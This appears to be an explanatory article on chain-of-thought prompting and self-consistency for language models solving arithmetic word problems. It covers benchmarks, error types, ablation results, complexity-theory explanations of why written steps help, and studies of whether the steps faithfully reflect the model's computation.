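# Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency as defences against arithmetic failures in language models

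## What goes wrong when a language model solves an arithmetic word problem?

Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency are two techniques for getting more correct answers from a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), from largely the same Google team, added self-consistency later that year. Much of the evidence for both comes from arithmetic word problems, which are short stories with numbers and a question at the end, like those children solve at school.

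A language model does not contain a calculator, so it can fail at sums that a pocket calculator can do. It produces the "9" after "3 + 6 =" the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Even the largest models of the time did badly on it, although a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

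### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It takes the user's text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, describes this process as a loop.

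When a language model solves an arithmetic problem, each new token depends on those already written. Cobbe and colleagues observed that their models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable. If a model had a 95 percent chance of getting each step right, and any wrong step made the answer wrong, it would solve about 90 percent of two-step problems but only 66 percent of eight-step problems.

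Greedy decoding, the simplest selection rule, always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same solution to a question each time. The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Most systems first adjust the probabilities with a number called the temperature, T, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, which Wang and colleagues used for the two largest models in their tests, the probabilities become about 69, 26 and 5 percent. At a temperature of 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the draw becomes greedy decoding. Temperature affects only the draw and does not change what the model has learned, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*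 (2026) points out.

Many systems also use top-k sampling, which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens and so keeps very unlikely ones out of the text. A sampled solution is one complete answer, including its steps, produced by such draws. Ten sampled solutions to the same question may use ten different sequences of steps and produce two or three different final numbers.

A prompt can include exemplars, which are solved examples placed before the real question. The model continues the text in the pattern that the exemplars set. In standard prompting, the exemplars show only questions and final answers. Brown and colleagues popularized this format in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues used it as the baseline for their own method.

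### The cafeteria problem

Wei and colleagues open their paper with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The prompt begins with one exemplar, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Under standard prompting, the exemplar gives only the answer, 11, and the model answers 27 to the apple problem. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplar also shows that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out its working for the apples, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer.

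The model's wrong answer, 27, can't be reached by adding and subtracting 23, 20 and 6, so a reader cannot tell from the output whether the model mixed up the story, dropped a step or made an arithmetic error. Under standard prompting, it had to answer straight after the question, without first writing down the intermediate result, 3. The worked answer can be checked line by line, although Wei and colleagues caution that how a model's computations support its answer remains an open question. They chose the cafeteria problem as an illustration, but the evidence that written steps raise accuracy comes from their tests on thousands of problems.

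Measuring a model's baseline accuracy without chain-of-thought has become harder since 2022. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. To get a bare answer, the researchers had to write the start of it for the model and cut off the output after a few words. A "direct answer" score from 2026 and a standard-prompting score from 2022 may therefore measure different things.

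### Five kinds of failure

Wei and colleagues also read wrong solutions that LaMDA, a Google model, had written for GSM8K problems, and sorted them by the change that would correct each one. Four of the failures in the table below come from their analysis. The pencil problem comes from *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021), and the wrong solution beside it is invented for illustration.

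| Failure | Problem | Wrong solution | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones. How many are gold? | 110 − 30 = 80 silver, so 110 − 80 = 30 gold | 70 |
| Missing step | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many. How many are there in both? | The second has 40, so the answer is 40 | 60 |
| Wrong number in an equation | Jill coaches 15 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for $30 an hour. How many hours is that a year? | 15 × 30 = 450 | 750 |
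| Calculation error | Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns on each rose. How many thorns are there? | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 | 600 |
| Misled by a distractor | Jack starts with 142 pencils and Dorothy with 50. He gives her 31 of his. How many does he have left? | 142 + 50 − 31 = 161 | 111 |

A calculation error is the narrowest of these failures because the set-up is right and only the result is wrong. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, defines it the same way. A calculator would fix the error in Dan's thorn problem but not the one in Jill's, because the equation itself has her hourly wage where the number of weeks should be.

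The missing step is harder to spot because every line of the recipe solution is true. The second recipe does have 40 instructions, but the solution stops before adding the other 20. In the problem about Gretchen's coins, the error comes earlier, in interpreting the story. If there are s silver coins, then s + (s + 30) = 110, so there are 40 silver coins and 70 gold ones. LaMDA's solution instead subtracts 30 from the total and calls the remainder silver. This gives 80 silver coins and 30 gold ones, although the question states that there are more gold coins than silver.

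One solution can contain more than one error. The table shows only part of Jill's problem, which asks for her yearly salary from 35 hours of teaching a week at $20 an hour and the 15 hours of coaching. After its mistake with the weeks, LaMDA wrote that 20 × 1750 + 30 × 450 comes to $36,500. That sum is $48,500, and the correct salary is $57,500. Wei and colleagues classified the solution by its wrong number and did not count the faulty sum. This is reasonable, but any tally of error types depends on such choices.

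A distractor is a statement in the question that does not affect the correct answer, such as Dorothy's 50 pencils. Errors caused by distractors differ from the other failures because they originate in the question. In the written solution, such an error may look like an extra step or a wrong number in an equation, and the surest way to detect it is to pose the problem with and without the distractor.

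Patel and colleagues had reason to suspect that such sentences would cause errors. When they deleted the question from each problem in two older test sets, leaving only the story, the best solver of the time still gave the expected answer to 78 percent of the problems in one set and 64 percent in the other. Evidently the wording of the story was often enough to give away the operation. A deliberately simple solver that ignored word order relied on single words. Given "3 letters at every house" and 24 letters in all, it multiplied 3 by 24 to find the number of houses, when it should have divided. These solvers were small programs built for word problems, so the finding does not carry over directly to large language models. Researchers later tested those models with distractors too, for instance in the GSM-IC test of 2023.

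The same kinds of error still appear in current work on harder mathematics. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) has separate error classes for ignoring a condition in the problem, misinterpreting a condition and miscalculating. It also has classes that were not needed for school arithmetic, such as misreading a chart.

### The test sets

GSM8K contains about 8,500 problems written by people, roughly 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical one, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, or 8 × 12 = 96, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Because some of the problems contain serious mistakes (fewer than 2 percent, by Cobbe and colleagues' estimate), small differences between scores near the top of the scale mean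 little.

Patel and colleagues built the SVAMP dataset in response to their own findings. Its 1,000 problems are at fourth-grade level or below, and none needs more than two operations. To make them, the team altered 100 existing problems by asking a different question about the same story, reversing the operation, or adding irrelevant information. The best solver they tried answered 43.8 percent correctly.

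MAWPS is a repository of 3,320 word problems that Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues gathered from earlier collections and websites (*MAWPS*, 2016). Papers often report results on one part of it, MultiArith, under its own name. MultiArith contains 600 two-operation problems that Roy and Roth took from a site of school worksheets (*Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, 2016), with 100 for each of six pairings such as addition followed by subtraction. None of the 600 contains an irrelevant quantity, so even a perfect score on MultiArith doesn't show that a model can ignore one.

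AQuA is harder and uses multiple-choice questions. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) started from questions in the style of the GMAT and GRE, the admission tests for American business and graduate schools, and paid online workers to write similar ones. The resulting dataset has about 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations. Each question has five options, so blind guessing scores about 20 percent, and a flawed solution leads to the correct option far more often than it would on a problem that asks for a number.

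### Reasoning models and the meaning of "defence"

All the models in the 2022 papers needed a prompt to write out their steps reliably. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) compares two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with two models that lack this training, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. According to Ariel and colleagues, by late 2026 users could no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so prompting these models for steps is redundant.

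Cobbe and colleagues used more training to reduce wrong answers. They trained one model on the GSM8K problems, then trained a second, called a verifier, to score 100 candidate solutions to each question and pick the best. Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, both introduced in 2022, need no such training.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out the intermediate steps before its final answer. The prompt either includes worked examples or, as Huang and Chang (2022) describe in their survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gives a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

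Self-consistency uses the same kind of prompt but samples several solutions to each question, 40 in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, and returns the most common final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so solutions that reach 9 by different routes all count as votes for 9.

A defence here is a method that reduces the number of wrong answers without retraining the model, so it can only make better use of abilities the model already has.

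## How does chain-of-thought prompting work, and why does it help?

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the text around the question, not the model. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and put all eight before every test question. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The chain of thought works out that the bagels cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars, then that she has 23 − 15 dollars left, then that 23 − 15 is 8, and ends with "The answer is 8."

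The other seven exemplars deal with trees, parked cars, chocolates, lollipops, toys, computers and golf balls. All of them end with "The answer is" and the final number, so a program can easily extract it. The real question comes last. Because all eight exemplar answers begin with working, the most probable continuation does too. By the time the model writes "The answer is", its intermediate results are already in the text.

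None of the eight exemplars needs more than two operations, while GSM8K problems take up to eight steps, so the model has to extend the pattern to longer solutions. Every number in the exemplars is needed for the answer, so the prompt has no example of ignoring irrelevant numbers. Wei and colleagues used these eight exemplars for all their arithmetic tests except AQuA, which is multiple-choice. For AQuA they used four solved problems from its training set.

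Wei et al. did not tune the wording of their exemplars, but they did test how much it mattered, using the largest version of LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, a common measure of model size). On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5 percent with standard prompting and 14.3 percent with the original chains of thought. Two co-authors wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, which gave 15.5 and 17.6 percent. A deliberately terse set gave 11.1 percent, and three sets drawn at random from GSM8K's training solutions gave between 12.6 and 12.7 percent. Every set beat standard prompting, but the size of the gain depended considerably on the wording. The best and worst sets were 6.5 points apart, compared with the original set's gain of 7.8 points.

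### An instruction instead of exemplars

A model can also write a chain of thought without an example in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the solved examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step." Researchers call this zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting because the prompt contains no solved examples.

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting takes two passes. In the first, the prompt contains the question and an instruction sentence that begins the answer, and the model continues with its working. In the second, the prompt contains the question, the working and the phrase "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. The second pass is necessary because no exemplar shows the model how to end its answer.

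Kojima and colleagues tested this mainly on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had also used. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Question with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight exemplars showing only answers (standard prompting) | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 93.0 | 48.7 |

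The instruction alone improved accuracy over the bare question by about four fifths as much as the eight worked exemplars did. It also improved the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 12.5 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K. Small differences between scores may not be meaningful, since Wei and colleagues had reported a different GSM8K score, 46.9 percent, for the same exemplars and model as in the bottom row.

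Kojima and colleagues then tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" reached only 57.5 percent, about 21 points behind the full sentence. Phrases unrelated to reasoning did no better than the bare question, with "Abrakadabra!" scoring 15.5 percent and "It's a beautiful day." scoring 13.1. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8. The single word "First," with its comma, scored 77.3 percent. It doesn't ask the model to reason, but the natural way to continue it is with a first step. A phrase seems to help to the extent that it gets the model to start writing steps.

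Exemplars can even lower accuracy if they set the wrong pattern. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model worked exemplars from a multiple-choice quiz on everyday knowledge, it solved 27.0 percent of MultiArith problems, far fewer than with the instruction alone. On AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, the same exemplars did almost as well as the instruction, at 31.9 percent against 33.5. They concluded, in line with earlier work, that models learn the answer format from exemplars more than the task.

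### The results of 2022

On GSM8K, replacing eight examples that gave only answers with eight worked solutions raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 17.9 to 56.9 percent, GPT-3's from 15.6 to 46.9 percent, and that of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, from 19.7 to 63.1 percent. PaLM and Codex overtook the best earlier result, the 55 percent that Cobbe and colleagues had reached with GPT-3 and their verifier.

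The models behind these figures are long out of date, but the figures remain useful because Wei and colleagues ran the same test on models of many sizes and on problems of different lengths. The next table compares GSM8K with two parts of the MAWPS collection: SingleOp, whose problems need one operation, and MultiArith, whose problems need two. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with standard prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting. B stands for billions of parameters, and the GPT-3 sizes are estimates.

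| Model | SingleOp | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 13.5 → 3.9 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 4.0 → 2.4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| Codex | 93.1 → 91.8 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 19.7 → 63.1 |
| LaMDA 8B | 8.0 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 2.4 | 3.2 → 1.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2 → 76.2 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 6.5 → 14.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 41.8 → 46.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9 → 85.6 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 9.6 → 29.9 |
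| PaLM 540B | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made most of the small models worse. Their GSM8K scores were already too low to fall much, but GPT-3 6.7B fell from 13.5 to 3.9 percent on the one-operation problems. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no logical sense, and often gave no usable final answer because the text repeated itself or never reached one. PaLM 8B was a partial exception, since it improved on both of the easier sets.

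Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy little on one-operation problems, even in large models, and several scores fell slightly. These problems have no intermediate result to write down, so there is little for a chain of thought to add. Wei and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to high starting scores, since a model that already solves 94 percent of a set cannot improve much. That can't explain all of it, because LaMDA 137B started at 73.2 percent on SingleOp and gained only three points, while it gained 37 on MultiArith.

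Standard prompting broke down when problems went from one operation to two. With it, GPT-3 175B solved 90.9 percent of the one-operation problems but only 33.8 percent of the two-operation problems. With a chain of thought, it solved 91.7 percent of the two-operation problems, about the same as its score on one operation. Evidently the model could carry out both operations, but usually not before writing anything. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in their stories as well as in length, but Codex and PaLM 540B show the same pattern.

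### What the ablations rule out

A chain of thought is longer than a bare answer, contains the equations, may help the model recall relevant knowledge, and puts intermediate results into words before the answer. To test these differences separately, Wei and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of a method and leave the rest alone. For each ablation, they rewrote the exemplars so that the model would imitate a different format. The table gives LaMDA 137B's scores in percent.

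| What the exemplars show | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer (standard prompting) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| One equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| The answer, then the chain of thought | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |
| A chain of thought, then the answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |

The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. Reordering the exemplars typically moved these scores by less than half a point. The first four rows therefore have similar scores, and only the full chain of thought differs clearly from the rest.

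The dots test whether a model benefits simply from having more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. Wei and colleagues had the model write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at the baseline on GSM8K and fell slightly on the other two datasets. Extra tokens without content did not help LaMDA, although a row of dots the length of an equation is much shorter than a full chain of thought.

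Putting the chain of thought after the answer tests a different explanation, that worked solutions merely remind the model of relevant knowledge from its training. The exemplars contain the same words as in the full method, but the model has to give its answer before it writes any steps. This variant scored 6.1 percent, so the steps give almost no benefit when they come too late to affect the answer.

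On the short problems of SVAMP, equation-only prompting did nearly as well as a full chain of thought (35.1 percent against 36.7), so the equation seems to provide most of the benefit there. On GSM8K it scored slightly below standard prompting, so for longer problems the explanation in words must help in a way that a single equation can't.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about ping-pong. Mike plays for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 percent more in the second 20, and the task is to find his total. When prompted for only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out the second half separately as 4 × 1.25 = 5 and gave the correct total of 9.

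The wrong equation takes 25 percent of 20, but the 20 is a number of minutes. To write the right equation, 4 + 4 × 1.25, the model must work out all at once which quantity the percentage refers to, that the first half also counts towards the total, and that the 40 minutes don't matter. A chain of thought lets the model work out these points one by one, in sentences that each repeat a small part of the story. Wei and colleagues give the same explanation, that the questions in GSM8K are too hard to turn directly into a single equation.

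The example is odder than the paper acknowledges. LaMDA set up the wrong equation, 4 + 20 × 0.25, and then miscalculated it. The correct value is 9, which is also the answer to the problem, so a calculator would have given the right answer by luck. A single equation can therefore fail because the model translates the story badly, or because it translates the story well but fails to evaluate a long expression in one step. The ablation can't separate these two causes, but theorists have studied the second closely.

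The LaMDA results call for some caution because the model was weak even by 2022 standards and failed on more than 85 percent of GSM8K with full chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues also ran the variations on PaLM 540B and describe the results for both models in the same terms. On either model, this kind of ablation measures how the model performs with an unfamiliar format, not how it could perform after training on that format.

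### Why written steps add computing power

All these models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. To choose the next token, the network passes the text so far through its layers once. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then runs a small calculation on the result. After the last layer, the network has to produce a token, however hard the question is.

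Beth's cookie problem takes three steps, and each step after the first uses the result of the previous one. A model that answers directly must fit all three into the layers of a single pass. If it writes out the steps, the network runs again for every token, and the text stores the intermediate results. For example, once the model has written that Beth has 8 dozen cookies, it can read the 8 on the next pass, just as it reads the numbers in the question, and use all its layers to multiply by 12.

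In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved theorems that formalise this intuition. Their first task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression with plus, minus, times, divide and brackets. To avoid long decimals, they use arithmetic modulo a prime number p, in which the only numbers are 0 to p − 1 and larger results wrap around, so every number is a single token. With p = 7, for instance, 5 × 4 gives 6, because 20 is 6 more than a multiple of 7.

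Each line of the chain of thought for this task does one operation and copies the rest of the expression. For (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 with p = 7, the lines are 5 × 4 − 1, then 6 − 1, then 5.

The negative theorem concerns a transformer that has to give the result at once, and it depends on three assumptions:

- The number of layers, L, is fixed. The width of the network, meaning how many values it stores at each position, grows no faster than some polynomial in the length n of the expression.
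- The network stores each value with a limited number of bits, on the order of log n. Real models also compute with limited precision, typically 16 or 32 bits.
- Two classes of problems from complexity theory, TC⁰ and NC¹, are not the same.

Both classes describe what circuits of simple logic gates can compute when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. A TC⁰ circuit has the same number of layers however long the input is, and its gates can check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. An NC¹ circuit has gates with only two inputs each, but its number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most specialists believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, but nobody had proved it by August 2026.

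Under these assumptions, Feng and colleagues proved that for any choice of L, p and polynomial, there is a length n at which no such transformer can correctly evaluate all expressions of up to n tokens. This is because transformers with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and polynomial size can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can, while evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹. If such transformers could handle every length, the two classes would be equal, which contradicts the third assumption.

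The positive theorem covers the same task with a chain of thought. For any p and any n, there is a transformer with 5 layers, 5 attention heads in each layer (a head is one unit that collects information from earlier positions) and a width that doesn't depend on n, that correctly writes the complete step-by-step solution for every expression of up to n tokens. Feng and colleagues proved this by constructing the network. Its attention heads find the next operation and copy the unchanged parts of the line, and the small calculations inside each layer look up the operation's result. Only the size of the network's parameter values grows with n, at most polynomially.

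A matching pair of theorems covers systems of linear equations. One of them shows that a network with 4 layers can write out the textbook method of eliminating one variable at a time. The problem about Gretchen's gold and silver coins is a small example of such a system.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call effective depth. A network with L layers that answers directly performs at most L layers of computation in sequence. When it feeds each output back into its input, later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the chain of dependent computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens written. On this account, direct answers are difficult more because some calculations must be done in order than because there are many of them. A wider network can do more calculations in parallel, but nested brackets force some to wait for the results of others.

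This also explains why the dots failed. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed so far, so they add no new information to the text. The network can do some extra computation at their positions, but the results don't return to the first layer, and the number of layers available before the answer stays the same. Extra positions can sometimes help, though. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) cites work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which meaningless filler words could replace written steps on some synthetic tasks.

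To see whether networks learn such solutions from data, Feng and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a million problems each, with either the intermediate steps or only the answers. On expressions with four to six operators, three-layer models trained with the steps were almost perfect. Models trained only on answers did far worse even with five layers, and their accuracy across all four tasks in the study was mostly below 60 percent. Extra layers usually helped these models and longer inputs hurt them, as the theory predicts. A three-layer model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on those with 16 to 18, so it had probably learned something more general than its training problems.

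It is unclear how much of this applies to school word problems. The negative theorem concerns some sufficiently large n, whereas a GSM8K problem has at most eight steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large network handling them all in one pass. It also doesn't cover turning a story into an expression, or long multiplication, since every number in the proof is a single token. Feng and colleagues note that they studied what a transformer can represent, and left open why a particular prompt triggers the steps and how models generalize from the solutions they have seen.

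Evidence from a real model fits the theory quite well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of what it calls the serial-depth bottleneck, cites tests of Codex from 2021 on small programming tasks that chain several text operations. Each added operation cut the share of solved tasks by a factor of two to three. At that rate, a model that solved 60 percent of tasks with one operation would solve 20 to 30 percent with two, and roughly 7 to 15 percent with three. That is a much steeper fall than a 5 percent chance of error at each step would produce.

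Later theory has widened the result beyond arithmetic. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends the argument to problems whose steps can't be done in parallel, and adds experiments on networks that have few layers. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies the TC⁰ limit to graphs (networks of points and links) and offers evidence that a transformer without a chain of thought can't decide whether a route connects two given points. According to the same paper, one long chain of thought can be as effective as exponentially many short ones, which matters for any method that samples many solutions.

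According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. With a long enough chain, they can solve much larger classes of problems, including PTIME, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the chain's length, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs mostly use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory, and each stretch of new tokens carries out one step of the machine. A chain can also be too short to help, and theorists have begun to calculate the minimum length that particular problems need.

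### Do the written steps produce the answer?

The theory shows that a model can use written steps to carry out a calculation. In any given case, though, the model might reach its answer in some other way and write plausible steps alongside. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

Wei and colleagues began by reading 50 GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA 137B had reached the correct answer, and found nearly all of them sound in logic and arithmetic. In the clearest exception, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go swimming and another third go into a cave. The question is how many are left. LaMDA calculated that a third is 12 penguins and gave 12 as its answer, without subtracting the two groups from 36. The answer was right only because the remaining third is also 12.

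Wei and colleagues count two of the 50 as right by luck in the main text, but only one in the appendix. Two is probably correct, because the appendix also mentions seven imperfect solutions and describes five of them as having minor flaws, which leaves two. The share is therefore 2 or 4 percent, and Wei and colleagues expect it to be much higher on multiple-choice tests.

In at least two of the five minor flaws, LaMDA wrote something false and still got the right number, so what it wrote can't be a complete record of how it got that number. In one solution, a store hires 60 elves and a third of them quit, and LaMDA wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40". The equation is false, but 40 is the right number. In another, 14 pieces of pie are left over. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 pieces, then subtracted 14 from 40 and correctly gave 26 as the number eaten.

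Reading a model's solution is a limited test of faithfulness because it can show that the steps are valid but not that the model needed them. A stronger test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. According to Wang and Wei's summary, Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by putting logical errors into chains of thought that models had written, and the models often ignored the errors. If a model gives the same answer after a step has been corrupted, the answer did not depend on that step. Wang and Wei also cite a 2023 experiment by another Wang and colleagues, in which invalid reasoning steps kept much of the benefit of valid ones.

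In their own experiment, Wang and Wei had one model write a chain of thought for a question, scrambled the text, and gave it to a second model, or back to the same one, which had only to state the answer. They used models from two recent open families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, logic and medicine. For one pairing of models, accuracy over 1,500 questions was as follows.

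| What the second model received with the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9 |
| The chain of thought with all its words in random order | 69.6 |
| The chain of thought cut into three-word pieces, in random order | 78.3 |
| The chain of thought with its sentences in random order | 83.5 |
| The intact chain of thought | 84.2 |

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by less than one point. If the second model had relied on the argument running from premise to conclusion, the drop should have been much larger. Even the same words in random order raised the score by almost 20 points. Wang and Wei infer that most of the benefit of a finished chain of thought comes from its words and from which words are next to each other, an idea they call local co-occurrence activation.

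Researchers tested several simpler explanations for why the chain of thought helped the second model. Removing every sentence that announced the answer changed accuracy very little, so the model was not just copying a conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic brought almost no gain, so the chain of thought contributes more than its subject matter. Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one lowered accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only 6 to 8 percent of the time.

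The result needs careful interpretation for arithmetic, because a short piece of text can contain a whole equation and its answer. Wang and Wei report that the pattern also holds on open-ended mathematical tasks, though the model sometimes needs slightly longer pieces of intact text, as one would expect with a chain of equations. In the cafeteria problem, the line "3 + 6 = 9" is five items long when spaces separate the symbols. A piece that keeps this line whole also keeps the answer, so a shuffled solution that contains it is still nearly as useful as an orderly one.

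More importantly, the experiment begins after the steps have been written, so it measures how a model uses a finished text, whereas the theory of effective depth is about how a model produces one. To write that 3 + 6 = 9, the first model needed the 3, which it had already worked out from 23 − 20. The order of steps can matter a great deal while the model is writing, even if it hardly matters once the results are on the page. Wang and Wei's finding therefore does not refute the computational explanation, but it does weaken the idea that the final answer emerges from something like reading through an argument.

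The 2022 scores give a rough estimate of how often the models needed the written steps. LaMDA 137B solved 14.3 percent of GSM8K with a chain of thought and 6.5 percent without. Even if the 14.3 percent includes every problem it solved without steps, at least 55 percent of its correct answers were on problems it got wrong when it answered directly. For PaLM 540B the share is at least 69 percent. On those problems the answer depended on the model writing something first, and the ablations show that neither the dots nor the bare equation could replace the steps on GSM8K. On the remaining problems the model may have been able to find the answer without the steps, so the steps could be accurate and still have played no part.

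## Which arithmetic errors does a chain of thought leave in place?

With a chain of thought, LaMDA 137B still got more than 85 percent of GSM8K problems wrong. Wei and colleagues counted each kind of error in a random sample of 50 of its wrong solutions.

| What the solution needed | Share of the 50 | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| A correct calculation, nothing else | 8% | Dan's rose bushes (3 × 25 × 8) |
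| The right number in an equation | 16% | Jill's coaching hours |
| One more step | 22% | The two recipes |
| A substantial rewrite | 54% | Gretchen's coins |

Almost all the solutions in the last row were based on a misreading of the story, and 8 of those 27 were also incoherent. In one of these problems, 20 percent of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The hip-hop share is three quarters of 80 percent, which is 60 percent. LaMDA wrote (25 + 20) − (25 + 20) = 100 percent.

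Calculation errors were common but seldom the only problem. Besides the 8 percent of solutions in the first row, another 34 percent contained a calculation error along with some other mistake. So 21 of the 50 solutions contained a calculation error, and a calculator alone would have fixed only four of them. With a sample this small, the true share of solutions that need only a calculator could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent.

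A larger model makes fewer mistakes of every type. Wei and colleagues also read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B, of which 20 contained errors in interpreting the story, 18 lacked one step and 7 had other faults. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each group. When asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the wire to 48 inches and answered 8. On a grocery bill problem, PaLM 62B added the 25 percent fee and the delivery charge but left out the $4 tip, which PaLM 540B included.

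PaLM's overall score on GSM8K rose from 29.9 to 56.9 percent between the two sizes, so the larger model must have solved at least 38 percent of the problems that the smaller one missed. Wei and colleagues caution that larger models also get more training computation, so size may not be the whole cause of the improvement.

### How small errors add up

A solution with n steps is right with probability pⁿ if each step is right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. At 95 percent accuracy per step, a model would get 90 percent of two-step problems right and 74 percent of six-step problems. To solve 90 percent of eight-step problems, it would need 98.7 percent accuracy per step, which means cutting its error rate from 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

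Errors are much more likely in long calculations. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model with 90 percent accuracy on each addition has less than a 1 percent chance of doing 50 of them without a mistake.

Some solutions recover from an error by luck, as LaMDA did in the penguin problem, but luck doesn't help much. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, prove a bound for calculations that apply the same operation again and again. Let ε be the chance of an error at a step, and let c be the highest chance that a step which starts from a wrong value lands on the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

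sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c.

As n grows, this bound falls towards c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of lucky recovery, the limit is a one in six chance of being right, however accurate the model was at the start.

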